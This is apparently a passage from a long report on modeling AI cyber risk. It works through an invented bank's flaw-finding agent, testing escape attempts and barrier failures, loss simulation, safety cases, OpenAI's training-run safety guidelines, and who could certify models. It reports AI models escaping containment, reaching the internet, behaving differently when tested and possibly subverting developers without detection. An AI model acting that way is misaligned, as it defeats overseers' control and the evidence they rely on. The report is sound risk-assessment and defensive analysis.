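*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed models of this kind. The team, led from the nonprofit SaferAI, modeled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Six of them concern "financially attractive and data-rich" targets, a broad class that groups banks with hospitals and technology firms.

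The team estimated each baseline from past attacks, then had to link an AI model's test results to how much harm attackers would do with it. For the tests, it chose Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real flaws that companies had paid outsiders to report. No data connect the test results to harm, so the whole risk model depends on expert judgments, such as how many criminal groups would attempt an attack if an AI model could solve a particular puzzle.

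The team approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. They discussed their disagreements in a workshop and then estimated again. A single scenario required 50 such estimates from each person, so the specialists covered only one, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts, and one human specialist looked for implausible answers.

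With the best AI of October 2025, the estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts explained that clumsy AI tools could get in a skilled attacker's way. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which by itself lowers an average, so part of the fall may come from the method.

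On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 15 percent of the humans'. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. When the estimates are multiplied together, the humans' figure for the increase in total harm could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts', so a bank would get very different answers depending on which group it asked.

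Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They see more value in comparisons, such as which step of an attack AI makes easiest. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a review from a workshop, also mentions this use. A defender who learns that one step holds attackers back can make that step harder without knowing the total loss.

The models also leave out how defenders would respond. On LessWrong, a commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post about this work, asked whether attacks would multiply once they became profitable, and whether victims would improve their defenses once they were losing too much. Krys, a SaferAI researcher, agreed that the models' static nature was "probably the biggest drawback for now", but he was not confident that asking experts for the total directly would work better.

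*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from a wider set of dangers. Its framework, which borrows from nuclear power and aerospace, has assessors trace many pathways from an AI system to harm, estimate the risk from each, and combine the estimates in a "risk report card". It comes as a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators. A wider search makes assessors less likely to miss a pathway, but they still need a defensible estimate for each one.

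### A computer worm as a test of forecasting

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines a single scenario in depth. A worm is malicious software that spreads by itself. Two worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, did about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively, by the paper's estimates. Both used an attack tool stolen from the US National Security Agency that could take over widely used software without the victim clicking on anything. Few people can build such a tool.

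The researchers asked 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) what would happen if AI removed that bottleneck. In the scenario, a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers could build such a tool in three months with an openly published model. In the risk model, the extra damage from the first major worm was roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Within each group of estimators, the top of the 90 percent interval was 10 to 100 times the bottom.

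When asked directly for the chance that a worm would do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 under this scenario, the median expert said 41 percent and the median superforecaster said 15 percent. Each figure was three to three and a half times the same group's estimate without the new AI ability. The two groups therefore agreed more closely on how much AI would multiply the risk than on the risk itself.

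There are reasons to distrust both the damage estimates and the forecasts of AI progress. Without any further AI progress, the median expert expected worms to do about $15 billion of damage a year, and the median superforecaster $10 billion. History since 2009 suggests about $1 billion, and Halstead and Righetti call the higher figures implausible. The same respondents expected the technology to advance more slowly than it has. The median expert expected AI to remove the bottleneck in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030. The survey ended in January 2026. By April, Mythos Preview had produced 181 working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws on which the previous model had managed two in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti find it hard to rule out that an openly published model of that class, without safeguards, would remove the bottleneck, though they do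 not claim that it has gone.

Other evidence also suggests that people underestimate AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 forecasting contest on two difficult benchmarks, in which professional forecasters predicted too little progress and experts predicted even less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that a good forecasting record on short-term, well-defined questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones.

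Nobody has yet scored experts' estimates of a bank's losses against what happened, so none of this shows how accurate they are. The worm survey suggests that experts can overestimate damage and underestimate capability, so a bank can't correct for their errors by adding a fixed margin. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that the NRC also relies on expert judgment for reactors. But reactor experts can check many of their guesses against decades of equipment records.

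### An invented bank

A bank assessing its own agent can replace some of these judgments with tests. All the figures for the following bank are invented.

The bank's flaw-finding agent carries out 10,000 tasks a year. The board accepts one serious unauthorized action in ten years, which is 0.1 a year, or 1 in 100,000 tasks. An unauthorized action is serious if the agent gets into a system other than its 20 test machines.

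The agent has completed 300 test tasks without trying to get out. The bank can therefore be 95 percent confident that the agent tries in at most 1 task in 100, which could still mean up to 100 attempts a year. To show a rate of at most 1 in 100,000 by testing the agent alone, the bank would need 300,000 tasks without an attempt, or 30 years of the agent's normal work.

The bank can instead show that most attempts would fail. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, divide expected loss into the chance that a system fails, the chance that the failure leads to harm, and the average cost of that harm. For this bank, the second term is the chance that a network barrier lets the agent through. Its engineers put that at 1 in 1,000:

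10,000 tasks × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 0.1 serious actions a year

This just meets the limit. But the engineers got their figure from ordinary faults, such as a wrong setting after an update. An agent that is good at finding flaws may find one in the barrier. Suppose the barrier fails 1 time in 50 when the agent is trying to get through:

10,000 tasks × 1/100 × 1/50 = 2 serious actions a year

That is 20 times the limit. Both calculations are for the same agent and barrier, but the first is wrong because it assumes the barrier's failures are independent of the agent's behavior.

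In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in ten billion, provided that they fail independently. Real AI safeguards may not fail independently. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites an earlier experiment on layered defenses against jailbreaks, in which every pair of defenses that the researchers could compare tended to fail on the same attacks. Most of this correlation disappeared when they compared attacks of similar difficulty, which suggests that a hard attack tends to beat several layers at once.

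Even a small doubt about independence matters. If the bank thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the right figure is 1 in 1,000 and a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 50, it should expect 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.29 serious actions a year. That is nearly three times its limit, and most of it comes from the 10 percent chance that the figure is 1 in 50.

### How many barrier tests the bank needs

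The bank can replace this doubt with a measurement by starting each barrier test when an agent is already trying to get out and recording whether the agent escapes. To support a rate of 1 escape in 1,000 attempts, the bank needs 3,000 tests with no escapes. To allow for one escape, it has to plan about 4,750 tests from the start.

A barrier that fails 1 time in 50 under pressure is much easier to detect. Running 150 tests would reveal at least one failure about 95 percent of the time. So a bank with little time can rule out the bad case in the example, even though it cannot yet confirm the good one.

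The bank can also split its testing evenly. With 950 clean agent tasks and 950 clean barrier tests, each rate is at most about 1 in 317, and the product is again 1 in 100,000. That takes 1,900 tests instead of 3,300, but it could cost more overall if barrier tests are much cheaper than full agent tasks, as they may be when an agent can start at the attempt.

If the bank multiplies two 95 percent limits, it can count on the result with only 90 percent confidence, because each limit has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong. Under the original plan, the bank would need about 370 agent tasks and 3,700 barrier tests to restore 95 percent confidence.

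The bank should also spread the tests over weeks and include the hours just after updates. If a maintenance mistake leaves a barrier open for nine hours a year, the barrier is open about one thousandth of the time, and three thousand tests on one quiet afternoon would almost certainly miss it. As in any test of what a model can do, the testers should push the approved model as hard as they can.

### What an incident might cost

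So far the calculation gives only the number of incidents, but some will be trivial and a few ruinous. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) describes a common way to represent this range of losses. The analyst takes a typical loss and a loss that only 5 percent of incidents exceed, then fits a log-normal curve, which has many small values and a long tail of large ones.

Suppose the bank's typical (median) incident costs $2 million and one in 20 costs more than $40 million. The average is then about $10.5 million, and the worst 5 percent of incidents account for 57 percent of total losses. The expected annual loss is about $1.05 million at 0.1 incidents a year and $21 million at 2 a year.

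A board would learn more from a simulation than from these averages. For each simulated year, the computer randomly draws how many incidents occur and how much each one costs. At an average of 0.1 incidents a year, about 90 percent of the years have none. The chance of at least one incident costing over $100 million is about 1 in 630 a year, but it rises to 1 in 32 if the barrier fails as often as in the bad case.

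These results depend heavily on the least certain input, the loss that one incident in 20 exceeds. If that figure is $80 million instead of $40 million, the average loss rises from $10.5 million to about $25 million, although the typical incident costs the same. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* also warns that a log-normal curve understates the most extreme losses. The bank can check its curve against real cases. Srivastava and Sah use the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 when its automated trading went wrong. Under the bank's curve, only about one incident in 650 would cost that much or more. If the bank's own specialists can easily describe how an escaped agent might cause such a loss, the curve is too optimistic.

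A simulation can also give a narrow range because its author used narrow assumptions. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) estimated a mean yearly loss of $92.58 million and a 95th percentile of $122.03 million, only about a third higher, after calibrating its model on a single incident at the casino company MGM Resorts. One incident can't show how much losses vary, so a bank should not treat that range as typical. Ziosi and colleagues warn more generally that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision.

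Insurers might eventually supply better loss data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a calculation insurers can use for AI agents, which multiplies severity, probability and usage. But it predicts that tables of past losses will go out of date quickly.

### The benefit, and the cost of refusing

The agent is meant to find flaws before an attacker does. Suppose the bank has a 5 percent chance each year of a break-in through its own software, at an average cost of $200 million, for an expected loss of $10 million a year. If earlier repairs reduce the chance to 3 percent, the agent saves an expected $4 million a year. It costs $1 million a year to run, which leaves $3 million to weigh against the harm it might do.

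| Chance that the barrier fails under pressure | Serious actions a year | Expected loss a year | Net benefit a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | $1.05 million | About $2 million |
| 1 in 350 | 0.29 | $3 million | About zero |
| 1 in 50 | 2 | $21 million | A loss of $18 million |

The $4 million benefit of using the agent is also the cost of refusing it, so an analyst who counts both overstates the case for approval. Refusing may have other costs, however. If human testers would do the work instead, the bank should include their pay and the cost of any accidents they cause.

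The $4 million figure also depends on staff repairing what the agent finds. Finding a flaw three months earlier gains nothing if a backlog then delays the repair by three months. The backlog is also becoming more dangerous. According to Halstead and Righetti, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could produce demonstration attacks for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the repair becoming available. They think users of common software plausibly take two weeks to three months to install 90 percent of repairs.

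All the losses in the table assume 100 attempts a year, the highest number consistent with the agent's tests. The bank should use that number to check the board's limit, because there it has to count uncertainty against the agent. But the same number would unfairly skew a comparison of costs and benefits, where the bank should use its best estimate of each. If its engineers expect 10 attempts a year, then even with the weak barrier the bank would expect only 0.2 serious actions and about $2.1 million in losses. The agent would then be worth using on average, but it would still break the board's limit of 0.1.

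The average loss also understates the cost to a bank that particularly wants to avoid large losses. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) treats expected loss as a lower bound on the security cost for risk-averse organizations. It finds that a firm facing very large losses from a breach may do best not to deploy AI at all.

The estimate can also help with smaller decisions, such as when to call in a human reviewer. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes doing so only when the expected loss justifies the cost. For this bank, the expected loss is about $105 per task with the strong barrier and $2,100 with the weak one. A $200 review that stops nine escapes in ten reduces the expected loss by about $95 per task with the strong barrier and $1,890 with the weak one. A bank that simply compared the review's cost with that reduction would skip the review with the strong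 barrier. Under the ALARP rule with a factor of 3, it would have to pay for the review with either barrier.

### Attackers with the same model

The calculation assumes that the yearly chance of an outside break-in stays at 5 percent without the agent and 3 percent with it. But attackers will adapt while the approval is in force. If they get a similar model and the chance without the agent rises from 5 to 10 percent, an agent that still prevents two in five break-ins saves $8 million a year instead of $4 million. The bank's remaining expected loss from break-ins still doubles, from $6 million to $12 million. Approving the agent may therefore be the right decision even in a year when the bank's total risk rises.

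An estimate of that change would have to come from models like SaferAI's, and it would be uncertain because we don't know how many attackers there are or what they will try. But the bank can repeat its calculation with several values for the outside threat. If approval makes sense at both 2 percent and 20 percent, the bank does not need to choose between them. Its limit on what the agent itself may do stays the same whichever value it uses.

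### Thirty banks with the same agent

Suppose 30 banks use the same agent and each correctly estimates 0.1 serious actions a year. If these actions occur independently, the group will have about three a year, usually at different banks. If they all come from one cause, such as a bad update from the supplier, all 30 banks will have one at the same time, about once every ten years on average. Each bank's estimate is correct in both cases, and the group's expected loss is the same, about $31.5 million a year. But in the second case the group loses about $315 million in a single year, not counting the harm that banks do to each other when many of them can't make payments.

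Reliability engineers often handle this with a beta factor, the share of failures that come from a common cause. All 30 banks would fail together about once a century if the beta factor were 10 percent, and once in 20 years if it were 50 percent. Engineers can estimate the factor for a type of generator from its past failures. Banks have no comparable record for AI agents, and a record of older agents might mislead them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that the errors of different AI models become more alike as the models become more capable. Spreading the 30 banks across several suppliers might therefore help less than it appears to.

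Halstead and Righetti describe a 2019 estimate by analysts at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that a worm hitting between 250,000 and 613,000 companies at once would cost $85 billion to $193 billion. The analysts called the scenarios unlikely but plausible. Bank supervisors could similarly estimate the severity of a failure of a widely used agent, though not its likelihood, by asking how many banks would stop making payments and for how long.

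## Putting the evidence into a safety case

After a bank has tested its flaw-finding agent and estimated the losses, its board has to decide whether the test logs, drill reports and simulation justify an approval. A safety case sets out the reasoning from the evidence to that decision, so anyone who disagrees can point to the step they reject. Developers of automated vehicles write safety cases under UL 4600, and OpenAI now wants them for the training of its own models.

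### From claim to evidence

The writer starts with a claim about a stated use and breaks it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to check. The writer attaches evidence, such as test results, to the narrowest claims, then gives an argument for why the evidence supports each claim and why the smaller claims together establish the main one. The writer also records assumptions, which are taken as true without evidence, and any doubts that might overturn a claim (safety engineers call these defeaters).

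The argument that connects the evidence to the claim is easy to leave out. A bank might claim that its agent will rarely try to act outside its scope in daily work, and offer as evidence that the agent never tried in testing. The bank then has to argue that its tests resemble the work, that its logs would have shown an attempt, and that the agent does not behave better when it recognizes a test.

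In a short case for the agent, the main claim might be that for the next year, in its approved configuration, it will keep the risk to payments within the board's limit. Five smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent in use is the one the bank tested | Daily automatic check against the approved configuration | The supplier may change the model without notice |
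| It rarely tries to leave its scope | Test runs on the machines it works on | It may meet a file unlike any in the tests |
| The barriers hold when it does try | Tests that start with an agent already trying to get out | It may find a route the testers missed |
| If the barriers fail, staff can restore payments in time | Recovery drills | The agent may have damaged the backups too |
| No attacker gets the list of unrepaired flaws | Encryption and access records | The supplier's computers also process the list |

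The case depends most on the barriers, because no practical number of tests on the agent alone could show that it meets the board's limit. For the barriers to hold, the test machines must have no route to the live system, no file the agent reads may contain a live password, and the agent must not be able to escape through the one outside connection, which goes to the model's supplier. An engineer can check the first condition against the network's settings and the second with a password scanner. The only evidence for the third is that testers tried to get through the connection and failed. This is the weakest claim in the case, since a better tester, or the next version of the model, might succeed.

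The bank would not need that claim if it ran the model inside the isolated network. To do so, it would need either the model's weights, which Anthropic and OpenAI do not hand over for their strongest models, or a weaker open-weight model. Writing the case at least shows the board what the bank would gain by accepting a weaker model.

### Reactors, oil platforms and the Nimrod

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Offshore oil and gas followed in 1992, after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 men. The regulator sets goals, and the operator, who knows the plant best, has to argue that the plant meets them rather than just tick off a list of rules. The method spread to the armed forces, and by 2014 about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case drawn in Goal Structuring Notation,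 a standard way to diagram claims and evidence.

The Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane, had a safety case. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had most likely leaked onto a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had been the best chance to catch the design flaws behind the fire.

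BAE Systems had prepared the case between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the case as paperwork to confirm this. The company left more than 40 percent of the hazards open and more than 30 percent unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without checking properly.

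A bank could easily repeat this mistake. By the time anyone writes the safety case, managers may have bought the agent, announced it and planned next year's budget around it. If the agent had already run for a year without apparent problems, it would be even more tempting to assume the agent is safe.

### When models were too weak to do harm

The first safety cases for frontier AI were mostly based on the argument that a model lacked the ability to cause a disaster. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described this kind of reasoning, now known as an inability argument, and Britain's AI Security Institute developed a template for applying it to cyber attacks. A developer lists the ways an attacker might use the model, chooses test tasks that require the same skills, and gives the model all reasonable help with them. If the model still fails, it probably can't add much to what attackers already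 do.

A great advantage of such an argument is that the developer does not have to show that the model behaves well or that its filters work. But the argument can still be careless. Feakins and colleagues found that the institute's template put evidence directly beneath a claim that a model posed no risk of novel cyber attack, with no argument to connect the two.

A developer can no longer argue that Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra is unable to break into a company network, because both have done it in tests. It has to argue that its filters stop criminals, that the model respects its limits, or that only trustworthy people have access. These claims are all harder to support, because filters face attackers who keep trying and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Arguing inability would not help a developer sell to a bank anyway, since a bank would have no reason to buy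 an agent that can't find ways into a system.

Anthropic moved toward a broader argument fairly early. *All the Labs AI Safety Plans* (2025 edition) quotes the company's earlier policy, which called for an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. The risk reports Anthropic now publishes serve much the same purpose. The August 2026 report also lists weaknesses in its own analysis, which is much more useful to a bank than an assurance alone.

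The report's appeal to experience with earlier models deserves some weight, but that experience resembles the Nimrod's 30 years of flying, and it is weaker evidence because models change more than the aircraft did. A risk report also covers the developer's model but not the bank's tools and passwords. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), one of the first proposals for using the method, likewise addressed companies that develop frontier models, not those that build products on them. The bank can use a risk report as evidence for its claim about how the agent behaves, but it has to write the rest of the safety case itself.

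### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage at which a model practices tasks and learns from scores. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

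The guidelines cover three technical subjects: containment, live monitoring, and training that discourages misbehavior. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how the process should work. After the team responsible for a run writes its case, someone from another team looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissent, and the first team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. The company also needs a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case.

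The dissent is the best protection here against a repeat of the Nimrod, provided its writer has nothing to fear. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that their dismissal from OpenAI had left former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the company's safety case program. They are one side in a dispute, so their letter does not settle why OpenAI dismissed them. But a bank reading an OpenAI safety case would have good reason to ask who wrote the dissent and whether that person still works at the company.

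The proposal is also narrow, covering reinforcement learning but not the use of a model inside the company or by customers, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed it as far better than current practice, but doubted that meeting every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He was uneasy about working from a list of risks, and he wanted OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehavior as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Both points apply to the bank, whose five claims cover only the failures its engineers thought of. If its agent tries to reach the live system and is blocked, that attempt is still evidence against the claim that the agent rarely tries.

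OpenAI paused training after one of its models got onto the internet, then resumed on 1 October with more safeguards, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Later that month, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, the kind of discovery the pause plan exists for. By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a model to pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

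### Have AI developers borrowed only the name?

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety assurance, argue that AI researchers justify using safety cases by pointing to the record of safety cases in other industries. That record offers little support if AI developers write the safety case about a finished model instead of using it to shape the design. Ziosi and colleagues similarly find that, more widely, new practices in frontier AI often fit badly with established risk management and may even undermine it.

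Feakins and colleagues also criticize how AI researchers divide the work, because a separate case for each stage of training could miss problems that arise from the stages together. They dispute the suggestion that arguments about a company's culture matter only for weak models, and think a more capable model needs a more careful organization around it. The main claim in their own example is that a frontier model does not lead to catastrophe. They list two hazards under that claim, help with weapons of mass destruction and deception by the model, each with controls during development, at release and afterward.

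Supporters of the AI work can reasonably answer that nobody knows which training choices reliably prevent a model from deceiving people, so safety cases have to rely more on tests of the finished model. The example in the critique uses evidence from existing AI safety research, so it has many of the same uncertainties. OpenAI's proposal, published after the critique, shifts the argument to training, which addresses part of the objection.

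Other critics doubt that safety cases are worth having. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer may stop testing once it has one convincing case. Feakins and colleagues reply that both objections describe safety cases done badly. Done properly, a safety case guides the collection of evidence from the start, and British defense rules require reviews until a system leaves service. This answers the objection to the method as written, but the Nimrod belonged to the same ministry that has these rules, so the critics are right to worry about how people use the method in practice.

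A bank can't change how a developer trained the model, but it can apply the critique to its own work. If it drafts the safety case before building the test network, it might notice the problem with the outside connection in time to choose a different design.

### How doubts combine

Suppose the main claim in a safety case depends on five smaller claims, and a reviewer is 95 percent sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the reviewer should be about 77 percent sure that all five are true. That figure falls to 75 percent if no two of the claims can be false together, and rises to 95 percent if any mistake would make all five false. A safety case can therefore have a one in four chance of containing a false claim even when each claim is well supported.

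Two claims that back each other up leave less doubt than either does alone, unless, as with safeguards, both depend on the same assumption. Such dependence can be hard to see. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, one of the outside groups whose work OpenAI describes as complementing its safety cases, is examining whether models have tried to subvert their developer during internal use and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind such attempts. If that reasoning is undetectable, an internal record showing no attempts is much weaker evidence that none occurred.

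Doubt about the argument also limits how small a risk anyone can claim. Suppose a case concludes that the chance of a payment stoppage is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the board is 99 percent sure that the reasoning is sound. If it is unsound, the board thinks the chance might be 1 in 20. The overall figure is then

0.99 × 1/10,000 + 0.01 × 1/20 ≈ 0.0006

or six times the stated risk, nearly all of it from the 1 percent chance of a bad argument. To support a much smaller figure, the bank would need far more confidence in its reasoning than people usually have in an argument about a new technology.

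*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) sorts the remaining doubts into four kinds, three of them from earlier work by Bloomfield and Rushby. In the bank's case, the first doubt is that the five claims might not be enough to establish the main one. The second is that there might be too few barrier tests. The third is that a valid step might not hold in its setting, as when the bank uses a recovery drill from a quiet Sunday to predict recovery on a payday. The fourth is that conditions outside the bank might change, for example because attackers get a better model. More testing would help mainly with the second doubt.

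### Scores for confidence, and reviewers who miss things

Engineers have proposed many ways to score such doubts. The simplest is to count how many have been resolved. If the bank has resolved nine of ten recorded doubts, its score is 9|10, a notation that *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) traces to Goodenough and colleagues. But this score ignores how serious each doubt is. The unresolved one might be the outside connection, and a writer could improve the ratio by adding ten trivial doubts and resolving them all.

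Other methods calculate how confidence passes from evidence up to the main claim. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains that in qualitative methods a doubt either refutes a claim or leaves it unchanged, whereas quantitative methods can express confidence as a number. *Certus* (2025) uses fuzzy sets, which represent a judgment such as "very high" as a blurred range instead of an exact number, and a doubt about a claim then lowers confidence in it. This suits the rough judgments experts make, but it can't make them more accurate. Graydon and Holloway reviewed a range of quantitative methods in 2017. They showed that the methods could give implausible results and found little evidence that any was trustworthy in practice.

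*Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence scores to create an illusion of rigor. It recommends recording each doubt with its possible impact, the assumptions behind it and, if someone dismisses it, the reason. This record is more useful to a bank's board than a score. A director may not know whether 87 percent confidence is justified, but can judge whether "the testers did not find a way out" is a good enough reason to dismiss the doubt about the outside connection.

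Someone still has to notice the doubts, and there is little research on how reliably reviewers do. In 2006 Greenwell and colleagues compiled a catalogue of fallacies, drawing partly on real safety arguments, that includes circular reasoning and leaving out key evidence. Reviewers can use it as a guide to what to look for, but it doesn't measure how often they find these fallacies, and the Nimrod's independent adviser missed far more obvious gaps. A supervisor could measure how reliable reviewers are by planting a few serious errors in a copy of a bank's safety case, such as a drill report for the wrong system, and counting how many they catch.

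## Who could issue the certificate

An outsider should review the bank's safety case, but the review protects nobody if the bank and its supplier can ignore it. A certifier would need access to the evidence, a criterion to judge it by, and the power to refuse a certificate. Several public and private bodies already examine frontier models or their developers, but none has all three for a model that a bank wants to use.

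| Body | What it may examine | Criterion | Can it refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Agency | Models that developers submit | A secret threshold for cyber capability | No |
| US and British AI testing institutes | Models that developers share | None for approval | No |
| California's verification organizations, from January 2027 | Models and systems, if the developer volunteers | State law | They can report a failure but cannot stop a release |
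| European Commission | General-purpose models offered in the EU | The EU's AI Act | Only after release |
| OpenAI's outside assessors | Models, records and staff that OpenAI agrees to | Questions agreed with OpenAI | No |
| ISO 42001 auditors | How a company manages AI | A published standard | They can refuse the company a certificate |

Bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, but their guidance gives them no pass mark for a frontier model.

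### Washington's secret threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on a classified benchmark of cyber capability. A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and works with the government to choose those partners. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports that earlier drafts allowed 90 days.

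Taking part is voluntary, and the order does not authorize mandatory licensing. In August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) predicted that banks could soon treat the test almost as a seal of inspection. That is a guess about commercial pressure, not evidence of what banks do. A bank that treated the test this way would be making a mistake, because the benchmark picks out models that are good at attacking computers. A covered model is therefore more hazardous than others. A model that is not covered may be weak, or its developer may never have submitted it.

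A bank also cannot look up what the test involves. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House finished the framework by its August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it, which left the thresholds, the covered models and the list of trusted partners unknown to the public. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

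That label has some basis, because the government has other ways to refuse. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) lists a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order and a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Neither followed published criteria. A bank whose flaw-finding agent ran on one of the Anthropic models could have needed its fallback for almost three weeks, for reasons unrelated to its safety case.

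The choice of trusted partners matters to banks because the order tells officials to help community banks, among others, get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. But the order gives no criteria for choosing partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that officials could use the choice against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The Defense Department had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had sued.

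### One agency that sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so outside experts can't catch its errors. Other agencies also do both. The FAA, for example, certifies aircraft under rules it writes itself, but those rules are public, so a manufacturer can dispute how the agency applied them and accident investigators can show where the rules failed. With a secret threshold, outsiders can't even tell whether the agency applied the same rule to two companies.

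The federation wants federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to act as third-party assessors, while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centers don't depend on money from AI developers, but they depend on the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA, so they would probably be better at finding technical mistakes than at resisting political pressure. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. De Mooy would go further and publish the threshold itself while keeping the tests secret. Export controls on encryption have long worked this way, with public limits on key length.

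The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is a civilian alternative to the NSA. In May it signed agreements to test unreleased models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, and by then it had completed more than 40 evaluations (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). An analyst told Gold that CAISI lacked the staff and computing power of the companies whose models it tests. OpenAI would prefer CAISI to the NSA as the main assessor, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. OpenAI proposes mandatory tests before release but opposes letting regulators decide whether a company may deploy a model (CSO Online, 2026, *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance*). Under that plan, a bank would get better information but would still have to decide for itself whether the model was safe enough.

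Britain's AISI also depends on developers' cooperation. It reportedly had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release. Lawfare asks whether the secret American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, British and European banks would lose advance test results from an institute that has published more useful evidence on these models than almost anyone else.

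On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor under the accord could tell a bank whether a company's controls work as the company describes, but the accord gives the auditor no power over model releases.

### What the states check

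California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework or makes false statements about its risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while government bodies check their claims. Each company therefore chooses how much risk is acceptable, and one with a lenient framework can comply fully.

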